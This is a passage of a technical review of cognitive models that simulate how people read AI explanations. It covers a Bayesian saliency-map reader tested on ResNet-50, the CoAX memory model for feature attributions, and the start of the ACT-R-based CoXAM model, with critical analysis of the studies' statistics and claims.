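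$$\frac{P(\text{quill} \mid e, x)}{P(\text{toaster} \mid e, x)} = \frac{P(\text{quill} \mid x)}{P(\text{toaster} \mid x)} \times \exp[\lambda(s_{\text{quill}} - s_{\text{toaster}})].$$

In the example this is $0.43 \times e^{2.5} = 5.2$, or odds of about five to one for the quill. Only the difference between the two similarities matters, so a map with similarities of 0.1 and 0.6 would change the reader's odds just as much, although it looks less like either drawing. A map that resembles both drawings equally doesn't change the reader's belief.

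### The experiment

The test used 89 photographs and one AI, a widely used image classifier called ResNet-50, which had labelled 30 of them correctly and 59 wrongly. Each question offered the true label and a false one. Where the AI had made a mistake, the false label was the AI's answer. Where it was right, the false label was a class that it often confused with the true one. Separate groups of people supplied the parts of the formula:

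| Task | People tested | People kept | Use in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the AI's label from the image alone | 50 | 41 | Prior |
| Draw the region for the true label | 160 | 65 | Likelihood |
| Draw the region for the false label | 80 | 72 | Likelihood |
| Predict the AI's label from the image and the saliency map | 59 | 46 | Answers to be predicted |

Yang, Folke and Shafto registered their hypotheses, models and tests before collecting the data. They departed from the plan once, by loosening the rule for excluding people from the drawing groups. The rule removed anyone whose drawings differed too much from the group's average, on the assumption that they had not paid attention. The original threshold would have removed 82 per cent of the true-label group, and the looser one still removed 95 of 160 people. The results were much the same with either threshold. However, the rule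 does not distinguish careless participants from those who find an unusual region important, so the average drawings may look more uniform than people's real expectations.

The two drawing groups also had different instructions. The true-label group only had to enclose the object, while the false-label group had to enclose the regions they believed the robot had attended to. The true-label drawings therefore recorded where the object was, which may differ from what a person would offer as an explanation. The two are probably close in a photograph of a single toaster, but they may not be in a picture of an office.

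The average accuracy of people's predictions, worked out from the regressions in the paper, was as follows:

| | AI was right, % | AI was wrong, % |
|---|---|---|
| People without a map | 86 | 33 |
| People with a map | 83 | 47 |
| Model with a map | 84 | 45 |

People without a map chose the true label in 73 per cent of trials, which is equally consistent with people projecting their own judgement onto the AI and with a general belief that AIs are usually right. The formula works in either case because it takes the prior from people's answers. The model doesn't use information about whether the AI was right, yet it reproduces both the large gain on the AI's mistakes and the small loss on its correct answers. It also worked for poor explanations, as the maps lowered people's accuracy on 33 of the 89 images.

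Across the images, the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was .86. This analysis was not part of the registered plan, and it makes the model look somewhat better than it is. Both the people and the model favour the true label, so both are more accurate on the 30 images that the AI got right than on the 59 that it got wrong. The predictions of a program that gave the true label a 70 per cent chance on every image would also correlate positively with the human results. Yang, Folke and Shafto give no correlation for the prior alone, so we can't tell how much the comparison of maps contributed to the .86.

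### What each part of the formula adds

Three ablations, versions of the model with one part removed or replaced, give better evidence on that question. The researchers fitted each version that has a $\lambda$ on 88 images, predicted people's answers on the remaining one, and repeated this until each image had been left out once. All three ablations did significantly worse than the full model.

| Change to the model | Increase in mean squared error | 95% interval |
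|---|---|---|
| No likelihood, prior only | 0.014 | 0.004 to 0.024 |
| L1 distance instead of cosine similarity | 0.005 | 0.001 to 0.010 |
| Non-monotonic likelihood instead of the exponential | 0.015 | 0.005 to 0.025 |

The prior-only result matters most because it means the formula captures something about how particular maps change people's answers, not just what they would have answered without them.

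L1 distance adds up the absolute differences between the two maps, pixel by pixel. The version that used it still achieved about two thirds of the full model's improvement over the prior, so most of the benefit comes from comparing the map with a drawing, not from the choice of measure. Yang, Folke and Shafto consider cosine similarity more natural for people because it captures the overlap between features, but it also compares the maps pixel by pixel. They also rescaled the maps differently for the two measures, so the difference in error may partly reflect the scaling.

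The third ablation used a beta distribution symmetric around a similarity of 0.5, so a map with a similarity of 0.2 counts as much as one with 0.8. In the toaster example, with $\lambda$ again at 5, it would lower the probability of the quill from 0.30 to 0.13, because 0.3 is closer to 0.5 than 0.8 is. Few would expect people to reason this way, and this version did no better than the prior alone. Its failure supports the general idea that a closer resemblance makes a label more believable, but it isn't evidence for Shepard's exponential curve in particular, since a straight line might have done as well.

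The model also makes a more basic assumption that none of the ablations tests, which is that a group's answers can be treated as one reader's confidence. If 70 per cent of the control group chose the toaster, the formula treats this as one reader who is 70 per cent sure. But the group might equally have consisted of 70 per cent who were certain of the toaster and 30 per cent who were certain of the quill, and Bayes' rule never changes the mind of anyone who is certain. The researchers would have needed each person's own prior and drawings to tell these cases apart. The model therefore predicts how a group's answers shift, but it doesn't simulate individual participants who differ from one another as real readers do.

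### Using it to compare saliency methods

To use the model as a benchmark, a researcher would pick a set of images and collect the priors and the drawings once. She would then produce maps with each saliency method, put them into the formula, and average the probability that the simulated reader gives to the AI's actual label. The priors and drawings don't depend on the saliency method, so testing another method would take only computing time.

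New images need new priors and new drawings, one for each label on offer. A new AI tested on the old images needs them too, because it will make different mistakes and the false labels will change. The 2022 experiment tested 290 people to obtain the priors and drawings, and another 59 to fit $\lambda$, for a total of 349. If a direct test of each saliency method also took 59 people, the formula would save participants only when someone wanted to compare six or more methods. Yang, Folke and Shafto say that the need for human drawings limits scaling, and suggest that a program might approximate them. The network that predicts gaze for the human saliency benchmark is one candidate, although it learned from labels that fitted the picture, and the formula also needs drawings for labels that don't.

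A larger limitation is that all 89 maps came from a single saliency method, which Yang, Vong and colleagues say is mathematically equivalent to RISE. The experiment therefore shows that the formula can distinguish more helpful maps from less helpful ones within one method, but it did not compare different methods.

Some other methods highlight scattered pixels where RISE produces soft blobs. Suppose such a map highlights one pixel in ten, evenly spread across exactly the region that people drew. Its cosine similarity to the drawing is 0.32, against 1 for a solid patch, so the formula predicts that it will have much less effect on readers, though they might still see the region's outline. The direction of this prediction is consistent with an experiment reviewed in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß and colleagues, 2024), which found that people classified images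 more accurately from connected regions than from pixelated ones.

Cosine similarity also gives the same score to two kinds of error that people judge differently. If an object covers 100 pixels, a map that marks the whole object and 100 pixels around it has a similarity of 0.71 to the object, and so does a map that marks only half of the object. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked 90 people which maps faithfully captured the object in a photograph. They accepted maps that were too large more readily than maps that were too small. As the overlap with the object grew, the number of maps they accepted also rose nearly twice as fast for heatmaps and contour lines as for plain black-and-white masks. The experiment is not a test of the 2022 model, because people judged how well a map fitted an object and did not predict an AI's answer,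 but the model uses cosine similarity to represent that judgement of fit. In the 2021 prediction task, however, showing the map as colours or as blurring made no significant difference.

Any score would also depend on how often the AI is wrong in the chosen images. The AI was wrong on 59 of the 89 images, and the maps raised people's accuracy by eight points on average. Accuracy rose by 14 points where the AI was wrong and fell by three where it was right. If both figures held for an AI that was right nine times out of ten, the same maps would lower people's accuracy by about one point.

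### Resemblance and faithfulness

Like the human saliency benchmark, the formula doesn't test whether a map is faithful to the AI. Any picture that resembles people's drawing of the quill will move the simulated reader towards the quill, no matter who or what produced it.

This makes the benchmark easy to cheat. A fake saliency method could look up the AI's answer and display the average human drawing for that label, without examining how the AI reached it. For the quill image, if the fake map had a similarity of 1 to the quill drawing and still 0.3 to the toaster drawing, the reader would be 93 per cent sure of the right answer. The fake method would outscore genuine ones on nearly every image, but people who used it would learn nothing about the AI except its output. The experiment doesn't show whether real readers would be fooled as easily, because all its maps came from the AI.

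There is some evidence that they would. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, including the 2022 experiment. She reports that people tend to infer that the AI is right when a map highlights informative areas, and that maps can make people agree with an AI more often without making them more accurate. The formula produces the first effect, because a map that covers the true object raises the probability of the true label. Müller also notes that automated scores of how closely a map matches human-selected areas typically disagree with the results of user studies. This finding applies less directly to the formula, which compares the map with the drawings for two labels and can give a map a better score for departing from the true object when the AI has made a mistake.

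A faithful map can mislead the simulated reader too. In the earlier case of the AI that recognises a fish by the angler's hands, the simulated reader would conclude that the AI probably chose some other label. This may well be what a person who has never seen the AI at work would conclude. But people can learn an AI's quirks from a few examples, while the formula carries nothing over from one image to the next.

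Two results in Müller's review show where this matters. In one, the AI often confused two similar species of fox, and saliency maps did not help people learn which of the two it would choose. The formula would predict this, because people would presumably draw similar regions for both foxes, and a map that resembles both drawings equally would not change their prediction. In the other, the AI had to distinguish two very similar types of leaf, and the maps did help people learn to predict its choice, although the same reasoning implies they should not have. A reader model would need some form of memory to account for the leaf result.

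### People and a network with the same maps

If a neural network could use a saliency map the way people do, nobody would have to collect drawings. Müller and colleagues tested how closely networks and people agree. They took 60 photographs and hid everything except the most important 5 per cent of each, which they chose in four ways. Two relied on people, who either had their gaze tracked or drew around the region that mattered. The other two were saliency methods, Grad-CAM and XRAI, applied to a ResNet-152, a larger relative of the AI in the 2022 experiment. Grad-CAM locates the features most active in the network's last layers, and XRAI divides the picture into regions and ranks them.

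In the stricter of two experiments, 24 people saw a label and then a fragment, and said whether they matched. The mismatches were hard, such as a windmill after the label "lighthouse". The network received the same fragments and was counted as correct if the true class was among its top five predictions out of 365 classes.

| Images | Reader | Gaze | Drawing | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
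| Objects | People, % errors | 4.0 | 4.2 | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| | Network, right out of 20 | 7 | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| Indoor scenes | People, % errors | 6.2 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 16.2 |
| | Network, right out of 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Landscapes | People, % errors | 12.9 | 10.4 | 15.0 | 19.4 |
| | Network, right out of 20 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Müller and colleagues conclude that people and the network largely agreed about the two saliency methods. Both did better with XRAI on objects and with Grad-CAM on landscapes. The evidence for agreement on landscapes is weak, because the network's result rests on three photographs and the difference between the methods was not significant for people. On indoor scenes, no comparison was possible until the researchers uncovered more of the picture. The network then did best with XRAI, the method people had struggled with most when they saw only small fragments.

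Human readers and the network differed most clearly on the fragments that came from people. Human readers did about equally well with the gaze and drawing fragments, while the network recognised 16 of the 20 objects from the drawing fragments and only 7 from the gaze fragments. The two kinds of fragment showed similar content, but the gaze fragments often consisted of separate blobs, which may have made the objects harder for the network to recognise. Replacing human readers with the network would therefore have shown a large difference between two explanations that worked about equally well for people.

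The human results are also evidence against using a single ranking of saliency methods for all images. On lighthouses and windmills, Grad-CAM often marked the base and left out the more informative upper part. On dining rooms, though, it tended to mark the dishes on the table, while XRAI marked chair seats and table legs. The photographs in the 2022 experiment came from ImageNet and a related collection, and Müller and colleagues describe ImageNet as centred on single objects. A benchmark built on those 89 images could favour XRAI even if the reader model were accurate, and a developer whose AI classifies pictures of rooms would then choose the worse method.

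## A memory-based model of how people read feature scores

The saliency formula treats each image separately, but people learn how an AI behaves from the cases they have already seen. CoAX (Cognitive-Oriented Attribution eXplanation) gives its simulated reader a memory for such cases. Each case is a table of five facts about a wine, a person or a patch of forest, sometimes with a bar beside each fact to show its score. The reader predicts which of two labels the AI chose. Bin Rawshan and colleagues based the model on recordings of students thinking aloud and fitted it to the answers of 335 other people. They then used it to compare four explanation methods without human participants.

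### How students read the bars

The 20 students were undergraduates from a range of subjects. Each did two sessions of ten cases, and each session used a different one of three displays: no explanation, feature importance or feature attribution. In sessions with explanations, they predicted the AI's label from the facts alone, predicted again with the bars in view, and then saw the AI's label. The researchers sorted the students' comments into four reasoning strategies.

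Students who saw no explanation used *sensitive-features categorisation*. They decided which features mattered in general, then recalled earlier cases with similar values on those features and ignored the rest. One student dismissed pH based on a single earlier wine.

In *salient-features categorisation*, the reader picks the features with the longest importance bars in the present case and recalls earlier cases with similar values for those features. The selected features can therefore change from case to case.

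In *attribution sum*, if the bars have signs, the reader adds up the bars for each label and chooses the label with the larger total. Students often looked only at the longest bars unless the result was close, and one just counted bars. Importance bars have no signs, so the reader first has to remember which label each value usually went with.

*Importance categorisation* is a misreading in which the reader looks for patterns in the bars and ignores the feature values. For example, the reader might conclude that a wine is Type 1 whenever vinegar taint has a longer bar than alcohol. This is unreliable because a feature's importance also depends on its value.

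Everyone who saw signed attributions used attribution sum, while those who saw importance bars used salient-features categorisation, attribution sum or importance categorisation. Some students stopped using the importance bars and went back to judging by a few sensitive features.

The students seem to have missed a shortcut. The importance display shows only the scores that support the AI's output, so all its bars point to the same label, and a reader who remembers the direction of one bar has the answer. One student instead assigned bars to both labels and weighed them against each other. This is understandable, since the tutorial in the later online study described the bars only as the level of importance the AI gives each value.

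### The memory model

CoAX's memory follows instance-based learning, a theory that people decide from experience by storing individual situations with their outcomes and relying on the ones most like the present. *Approaches to Cognitive Modeling in Dynamic Systems Control* traces one use of the idea to an experiment with a simulated sugar factory, where people had to keep production within a target range by changing the number of workers. Most could control the factory better than chance but could not describe how it worked, which is what we would expect if they were recalling what had worked before. *SpeedyIBL* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2021) lists later applications, including models of cyber defence and of how people detect phishing.

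The simulated reader in CoAX stores each training case $x'$ with the AI's label. When a new case $x$ arrives, each stored case receives a strength

$$S(x, x') = \exp[-\alpha\, d(x,x') + A], \qquad A = -0.5 \ln(\Delta t).$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two cases, $\alpha$ sets how quickly strength falls with distance, and $\Delta t$ is the time since the reader stored the case. The activation $A$ represents how available the memory still is. Since $e^A = 1/\sqrt{\Delta t}$, a memory that is four times as old counts half as much. The reader retrieves only memories whose activation is at least $\rho$, the retrieval threshold. The retrieved memories then vote, and the probability of a label is its share of the total strength:

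$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{x' \text{ with label } y} S(x,x')}{\sum_{x'} S(x,x')}.$$

Suppose a reader with $\alpha = 5$ retrieves two memories:

| | Label-1 memory | Label-2 memory |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Age | 4 | 1 |
| Activation | $-0.5 \ln 4 = -0.69$ | $-0.5 \ln 1 = 0$ |
| Strength | $e^{-0.5-0.69} = 0.30$ | $e^{-1.5} = 0.22$ |
| Share of the vote | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The older memory is slightly stronger because it is closer. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found much higher values of $\alpha$ for real people, averaging 24 to 31 depending on the strategy. With $\alpha = 25$, the same two memories give label 1 a probability of 0.99. Doubling a memory's distance from 0.1 to 0.2 then cuts its strength to a twelfth, while doubling its age cuts it by only 29 per cent. The typical fitted reader therefore relies heavily on the closest match, and a memory's age makes little difference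 unless two matches are almost equally close.

The voting rule comes from the Generalized Context Model, a standard psychological model of how people sort things into categories. *Prototype or Exemplar Representations in the 5/5 Category Learning Task* uses a version that gives every feature an attention weight between 0 and 1. CoAX simplifies this by comparing cases on only $k$ selected features.

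CoAX also simplifies instance-based learning. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues set out, a memory gains activation each time the person meets the same situation again, and random noise makes recall vary from one occasion to the next. The probability of retrieving memory $i$ depends on its total activation $\Lambda_i$, which includes similarity:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{\Lambda_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\Lambda_j/\tau}}.$$

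The parameter $\tau$ controls how strongly retrieval favours the most active memories. This formula reduces to the vote in CoAX if every case appears once, there is no noise, and $\tau$ is 1.

CoAX weakens old memories by multiplying each example's similarity by its age raised to a negative power. *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory* (Hutchinson, Little and Osth, 2026) provides independent evidence for this rule. It reanalysed an experiment in which people sorted 14 nonsense words into two categories over 616 trials. A model with the same rule fitted people's answers better than it did without forgetting, and better than a model in which people compare each word with a typical member of each category. A model that combined stored examples with typical members fitted about as well, so the data do not show which kind of memory people used.

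The experiment's original researchers found no advantage for forgetting. Hutchinson and colleagues suspect this was partly because those researchers used a fixed forgetting rate. CoAX also fixes the rate, at 0.5 for everyone, so virtual participants can differ in forgetting only through the threshold $\rho$. The average fitted thresholds correspond to forgetting a case after roughly 100 to 190 units of time, but Bin Rawshan and colleagues do not state the unit. If it is one trial, the average reader forgets nothing within a session, whereas if it is one second, the reader forgets every training case in about three minutes.

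### From memories to answers

The strategies use this memory in different ways. For sensitive-features categorisation, CoAX has to choose the features that best separate the two labels. It ranks each feature $r$ by a t statistic, which compares the gap between the labels with the variation within each:

$$t_r = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{\sqrt{v_1/N_1 + v_2/N_2}}.$$

For each label, $m$ is the feature's average value, $v$ is its variance (the standard deviation squared) and $N$ is the number of stored cases. Suppose the reader has seen five wines of each type. If average alcohol is 12 for one type and 10 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, then $t = 3.2$. If average pH is 3.3 and 3.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in both, then $t = 1.1$. A reader who can attend to only one feature will therefore choose alcohol. The formula represents a reader's hunch about what matters, not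 a calculation done in the head. A student may judge less carefully than the formula implies, for example by dismissing pH after one wine.

In salient-features categorisation, the reader stores only the $k$ features with the highest importance scores and compares cases on those. When the bars disappear, the reader can still recall the stored values but has none for the other features. Importance categorisation works like sensitive-features categorisation, but uses the scores in place of the values.

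Attribution sum turns the scores into a probability. With importance bars, the formula is

$$P(\text{label 1}) = \sigma\Big(\zeta \sum_r a_r^+ y_r\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $a_r^+$ is the length of the bar for feature $r$ and $y_r$ is $+1$ or $-1$, depending on which label the reader's memories associate with the feature's value. The parameter $\zeta$ sets how decisively the reader responds to the total. With signed attributions, the display supplies the directions and the reader only has to add up the scores.

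Suppose an invented wine has attributions of +0.6 for alcohol, +0.3 for sulphates, −0.4 for vinegar taint and −0.1 for pH. These add up to +0.4, which gives label 1 a probability of 0.75 when $\zeta = 2.8$, the average fitted value. The importance display for the same wine shows only the bars for alcohol and sulphates. A reader who remembers both directions correctly gets a total of 0.9 and a probability of 0.93, because the display leaves out both negative attributions. If she remembers sulphates the wrong way round, the probability falls to 0.70. If she reverses alcohol instead, it falls to 0.30 and she will probably give the wrong answer.

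CoAX also includes a random strategy that gives each label a probability of 0.5, for participants who were not really trying.

### The main study

The 335 participants were online workers with a median age of 29. Another 165 had failed a test on how to read the display, so the results describe people who understood the bars. Each participant worked with one dataset and one kind of display. The Wine Quality and Adult Income groups saw LIME explanations, and the Forest Cover group saw SHAP explanations. Each of the two sessions had 10 training cases followed by 36 test cases, 18 with the explanation and 18 without. In the no-explanation condition, all 36 test cases used the same display format.

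This table gives the percentage of correct predictions by people and by virtual participants:

| Explanation in training | At test | Income: people | Income: CoAX | Forest: people | Forest: CoAX | Wine: people | Wine: CoAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | With | 85.8 | 78.9 | 94.7 | 96.4 | 83.8 | 80.9 |
| Importance | With | 80.1 | 77.4 | 61.7 | 64.6 | 65.4 | 65.8 |
| Attribution | Without | 79.7 | 73.4 | 56.6 | 56.2 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
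| Importance | Without | 73.7 | 69.3 | 58.6 | 57.5 | 69.1 | 68.8 |
| None | Without | 68.4 | 60.5 | 58.0 | 55.8 | 61.3 | 64.8 |

When people could see the bars, they did much better with attribution than with importance on forests and wines. On incomes, the gap was about six points and not significant. A large advantage for attribution is unsurprising because its signed scores reveal the answer.

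Bin Rawshan and colleagues also report that people who had trained with explanations significantly outperformed the no-explanation group after the explanations were removed, though they add that the details vary by dataset. Their tests support this in only one of six comparisons, feature importance on the wine dataset. On the forest dataset, people who had trained with attribution did slightly worse than people who had never seen an explanation. The study may have been too small to detect such effects, since participants had a one-in-seven chance of being assigned to the no-explanation condition, which works out to about 16 people per dataset.

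### Which strategies people used

Bin Rawshan and colleagues could not feasibly ask participants about their strategy on every trial, so they inferred it. They fitted each candidate strategy to the 18 answers in a test block and chose the one with the lowest BIC, a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters. Random answering fitted best for 14.2 per cent of participants, whom they excluded from the analysis of strategies.

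When attribution was on the screen, the attribution-sum strategy fitted everyone else best. After the attribution was removed, 32 to 65 per cent of them kept using that strategy, depending on the dataset, and the rest used sensitive-features categorisation. Everyone in the no-explanation group matched sensitive-features categorisation, which was almost inevitable because the other strategies need scores they had never seen.

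With importance bars on the screen, the shares were:

| Strategy | Share across datasets, % |
|---|---|
| Attribution sum | 37–39 |
| Sensitive-features categorisation | 22–35 |
| Salient-features categorisation | 18–37 |
| Importance categorisation | 3–7 |

If the labels are right, between a fifth and a third of these readers ignored the explanation. This would be useful to a developer, because the remedy would be a better tutorial rather than a better explanation method.

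Attribution sum also produced the most accurate answers from importance bars. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that it is the most effective strategy, but the method of inference makes this partly circular, because a strategy that usually gives the right answer will also fit people who are usually right for some other reason. To tell these people apart from those who actually use the strategy, the researchers would need evidence that doesn't depend on accuracy, such as eye-tracking or brief interviews after a few trials.

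### How closely CoAX matches people

To simulate the study, Bin Rawshan and colleagues created virtual participants with settings and strategies in the proportions they had inferred from the real ones. They report a correlation of .988 between human and simulated accuracy by type of explanation. The correlation calculated from the published means for the five Adult Income groups is about .96. When they divided the Adult Income participants by strategy as well as type of explanation, the correlation was .952. These comparisons use the same people whose answers set the model's parameters.

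For a benchmark, the order of the conditions matters more than the correlation. CoAX puts the five conditions in the human order on incomes and wines, and on forests it reverses only two conditions, which differed by 1.4 points in the human data. It also reproduces the large gap between attribution and importance on forests, with 32 points compared to 33 for people. It underestimates that gap on incomes, with 1.5 points compared to 5.7 for people.

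CoAX underestimates people's performance in all five income conditions, by up to eight points. One likely reason is that most adults already have some idea of how education and age relate to income, while the simulated reader starts with an empty memory. The simulation is closer to people's performance on the forest task, where few of the online workers would have known how hillshade relates to forest type.

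The human data provide a weaker test of the model once the strategies are separated. There are 11 combinations of display, test condition and strategy. On incomes, only 9 of the 55 possible pairs differed significantly among people, so many different rankings would have been compatible with the results. The model clearly mismatched the wine data. Virtual participants who had trained with importance bars and used attribution sum from memory were in the most accurate group, while the corresponding people were near the bottom.

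### The comparison with machine-learning models

Bin Rawshan and colleagues also compared CoAX with three ordinary machine-learning models: a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour method (KNN), which copies the labels of the most similar training cases, and a small neural network known as a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each learned the AI's labels from a participant's ten training cases, and the researchers tuned its settings to that participant's answers. The average misfit, with NLL per trial, was as follows:

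| Display | Measure | Tree | KNN | MLP | CoAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | NLL | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| | BIC | 27.7 | 26.7 | 27.7 | 26.0 |
| Importance | NLL | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| | BIC | 27.4 | 27.0 | 27.4 | 25.8 |
| Attribution | NLL | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| | BIC | 26.7 | 22.3 | 21.3 | 25.7 |

CoAX has the lowest NLL throughout. For attribution, its NLL of 0.31 means it gave the person's answer a probability of about 0.73 on a typical trial, compared with 0.65 for the MLP. The paper's table marks CoAX's BIC for attribution as the best, but KNN and the MLP both have better BICs.

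The penalty for parameters explains the reversal. With 18 trials, each parameter adds $\ln 18 = 2.89$ to the BIC, and the rest is twice the total NLL:

- MLP: $2 \times 18 \times 0.43 = 15.5$. The remaining 5.8 points are the penalty for two parameters.
- CoAX: $2 \times 18 \times 0.31 = 11.2$. The remaining 14.5 points are the penalty for five parameters.

Five parameters seems too many, since the paper's list of settings includes only three for attribution sum ($\zeta$, $k$ and $\rho$). With three, the BIC would be $11.2 + 8.7 = 19.8$ after rounding, and CoAX would beat the MLP. The same calculation implies about three parameters for the no-explanation condition and four for importance. The published BIC therefore doesn't support the claim that CoAX fits best with attribution, but a corrected one might.

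A model that guesses at random, with no parameters and a probability of 0.5 for every answer, has a BIC of $36 \ln 2 = 24.95$, which is lower than all three averages for CoAX. This is hard to reconcile with how Bin Rawshan and colleagues chose the strategies. If random answering was always a candidate and the lowest BIC won, neither any block's BIC nor the average could have exceeded 24.95. Either the published BIC values differ from the ones used to choose strategies, or the random strategy was penalized for parameters it doesn't have.

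The NLL comparison also has problems. CoAX can switch to whichever strategy best fits a person's answers, and this freedom doesn't count as a parameter. The machine-learning models had to learn from ten examples that signed scores add up to the answer, while CoAX has the addition built in and the human participants had a tutorial on what the bars meant. The comparison also lacks a baseline that uses only each person's average accuracy, which is needed to show how well CoAX predicts the specific cases a person gets wrong.

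### Virtual experiments with four explanation methods

After fitting the model, Bin Rawshan and colleagues used it much like a benchmark. They had 100 virtual participants per condition read explanations from SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and Input Gradients for neural networks that classified wines and forests. Input Gradients scores a feature by how strongly a tiny change in it affects the AI's output. Integrated Gradients adds up these effects along a path from a reference input to the actual one, so its scores account for the whole difference in output between the two inputs.

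Virtual participants did better with signed attributions than with importance bars, whichever method produced the scores. SHAP and LIME gave similar results, although LIME was less helpful than SHAP for attribution, perhaps because it is less faithful to the AI. Input Gradients gave the worst results. Bin Rawshan and colleagues offer these results as hypotheses for later studies to test on people.

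The human data could not have tested them. No participant saw Integrated Gradients or Input Gradients. Those who saw SHAP worked with forest data, while those who saw LIME worked with wine or income data, so any difference between SHAP and LIME in the human results could equally be due to the data.

For signed attributions, the ranking also depends very little on the cognitive part of the model. The virtual reader adds up the scores without consulting its memory, so its accuracy depends mainly on how often the scores add up to the AI's answer. A developer could check that with a few lines of code. Input Gradients would probably do badly on this check because its scores need not add up to the output. Importance bars are a better test of CoAX because the virtual reader has to remember which way each feature points.

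The units of the scores could also affect the ranking. In the wine example, doubling every score would raise the probability of label 1 from 0.75 to 0.90, although the explanation would contain the same information. A fair comparison therefore needs to put all methods' scores on a common scale, or a method could rank higher just by producing larger numbers.

LIME's explanations also vary from run to run because it samples inputs at random. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured this variation by repeating LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that also relies on sampling, on unchanged inputs. The researchers then changed how the data represented age. This changed the age score by more than the random variation in all six conditions with KernelSHAP, but in only two with LIME. Rerunning LIME altered the ranking of features more than the change in the data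 did. A small gap between SHAP and LIME on a benchmark could therefore disappear on the next run, unless the virtual participants read several explanations of each case.

Repeating the virtual experiments will also require better information about the settings. The paper reports standard deviations of 32 to 35 for $\alpha$, although the search allowed only values from 1 to 40. Values in that range with the reported averages cannot have a standard deviation above about 19.

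Two further experiments varied the number of training cases from 1 to 13 and the number of features from 1 to 9. More training improved predictions without an explanation until they levelled off, but made no difference to predictions with attribution. More features made predictions without an explanation worse and predictions with attribution better. The improvement with attribution is somewhat doubtful, because the simulated reader adds up nine bars as reliably as five. Abdul and colleagues found that people took longer to read a chart with each extra bar, and Chen and colleagues' pilot participants struggled with as few as three features. All the human participants in the CoAX study saw five features.

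### Other formats

CoAX handles only feature scores. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that it could store a counterfactual example as another case and treat a concept such as stripes as another column in the table. Instance-based learning can also use data other than tables. In *AIBL* (2026), an extension of the theory, encoders turn text, images and tabular records into lists of numbers, and the model retrieves cases based on the distances between these lists. In a cognitive model of readers, those distances would also have to match what people find similar.

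If-then rules need a different kind of memory, because someone who has studied a decision tree remembers thresholds, such as alcohol above 11, and may not remember any particular wine. In the CoAX paper, Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest storing the thresholds but leave this to future work.

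## One model for two formats: rules and weights

CoXAM (Cognitive XAI-Adaptive Model) is a simulated reader that can store both the thresholds of a decision tree and the factors of a linear model. Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether rules or weights help people more, so Bin Rawshan and colleagues wanted one model that could simulate reading both and show where each fails. Their study is the most direct test so far of whether a single reader model can be used to compare formats.

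Unlike the feature scores in CoAX, the explanations in this study are global, so people can gradually memorize the tree or the table.

### How students used the tree and the table

Bin Rawshan and colleagues again began by asking students to think aloud. Each of the 24 undergraduates used both formats. Some judged wines and others judged mushrooms. The labels were "Type 1" and "Type 2", so nobody could rely on knowing which mushrooms are poisonous.

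To predict the AI's output from the table, some students multiplied values by factors and roughly added up the products, ignoring the small ones (*approximate calculation*). One student found this too hard whenever the total came close to zero. Others formed an overall impression without multiplying. They remembered that alcohol, for example, counts towards Type 2, and looked at whether the wine's alcohol level was high or low. *Mental weighing* is a clearer name for this strategy than the paper's term, feature attribution, because the students produced the scores in their heads. With the tree, students followed the path (*tree traversal*).

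For the counterfactual task, some students used *inverse calculation*, working out how far the total was from zero and dividing by a factor. One student needed to lower a mushroom's total by 290, saw that height had a factor of 90, and concluded that the height should fall by a little over 3. Students could not do this once the table disappeared. *Inverse mental weighing* uses an impression of the total instead of the calculated sum. With the tree, students used *threshold crossing*, moving a feature past a threshold at the top or bottom of the path. With either format, some repeated an edit from an earlier case, which the paper calls the availability heuristic.

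### Memory for factors and thresholds

CoXAM's memory comes from ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought – Rational). *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* (2017) describes ACT-R as a popular cognitive architecture, meaning a general theory of human thinking that runs as a program. CoXAM uses only ACT-R's account of how people store and recall facts, so ACT-R's successes elsewhere do not validate the rest of CoXAM.

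In ACT-R, a memory is a chunk, a small record with labelled slots such as "feature: alcohol, factor: 0.8". To recall the factor, the reader searches with the cue "feature: alcohol". Each chunk has an activation

$$A = \ln\Big(\sum_j \Delta t_j^{-0.5}\Big) - m + \varepsilon,$$

where $\Delta t_j$ is the time since the reader's $j$-th use of the chunk, $m$ is the number of slots that don't match the cue, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The reader recalls the chunk with the highest activation if it exceeds the retrieval threshold $\rho$. Old memories fade at the same rate as in CoAX, but here every further use strengthens them.

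Suppose someone used the alcohol factor 10, 40 and 160 seconds ago, and the sulphates factor once, 40 seconds ago. Without noise, their activations are −0.59 and −1.84. If the threshold $\rho$ is −1.5 and the noise has a scale of 0.5, the alcohol factor's activation exceeds the threshold 86 per cent of the time and the sulphates factor's 33 per cent.

A table of factors needs one chunk per factor. A tree needs three chunks per node, for the feature, the threshold and the branch to the next node, plus one for each label. A path with three conditions takes ten recalls, and a table with six factors takes six. If each recall succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the reader remembers the whole path in 60 per cent of cases and the whole table in 74 per cent. Forgetting a factor also matters less, because it removes only one term from the sum, while a reader who forgets a branch can't reach the label.

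The mismatch term produces a common mistake, which is using the wrong threshold. One student compared a wine with a threshold of 0.56 when the right one was 0.72. In CoXAM, a threshold for the same feature at a different node has one mismatched slot, which lowers its activation by 1. If the reader has used that wrong threshold often and recently, it can still have a higher activation than the right one.

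### From evidence to an answer

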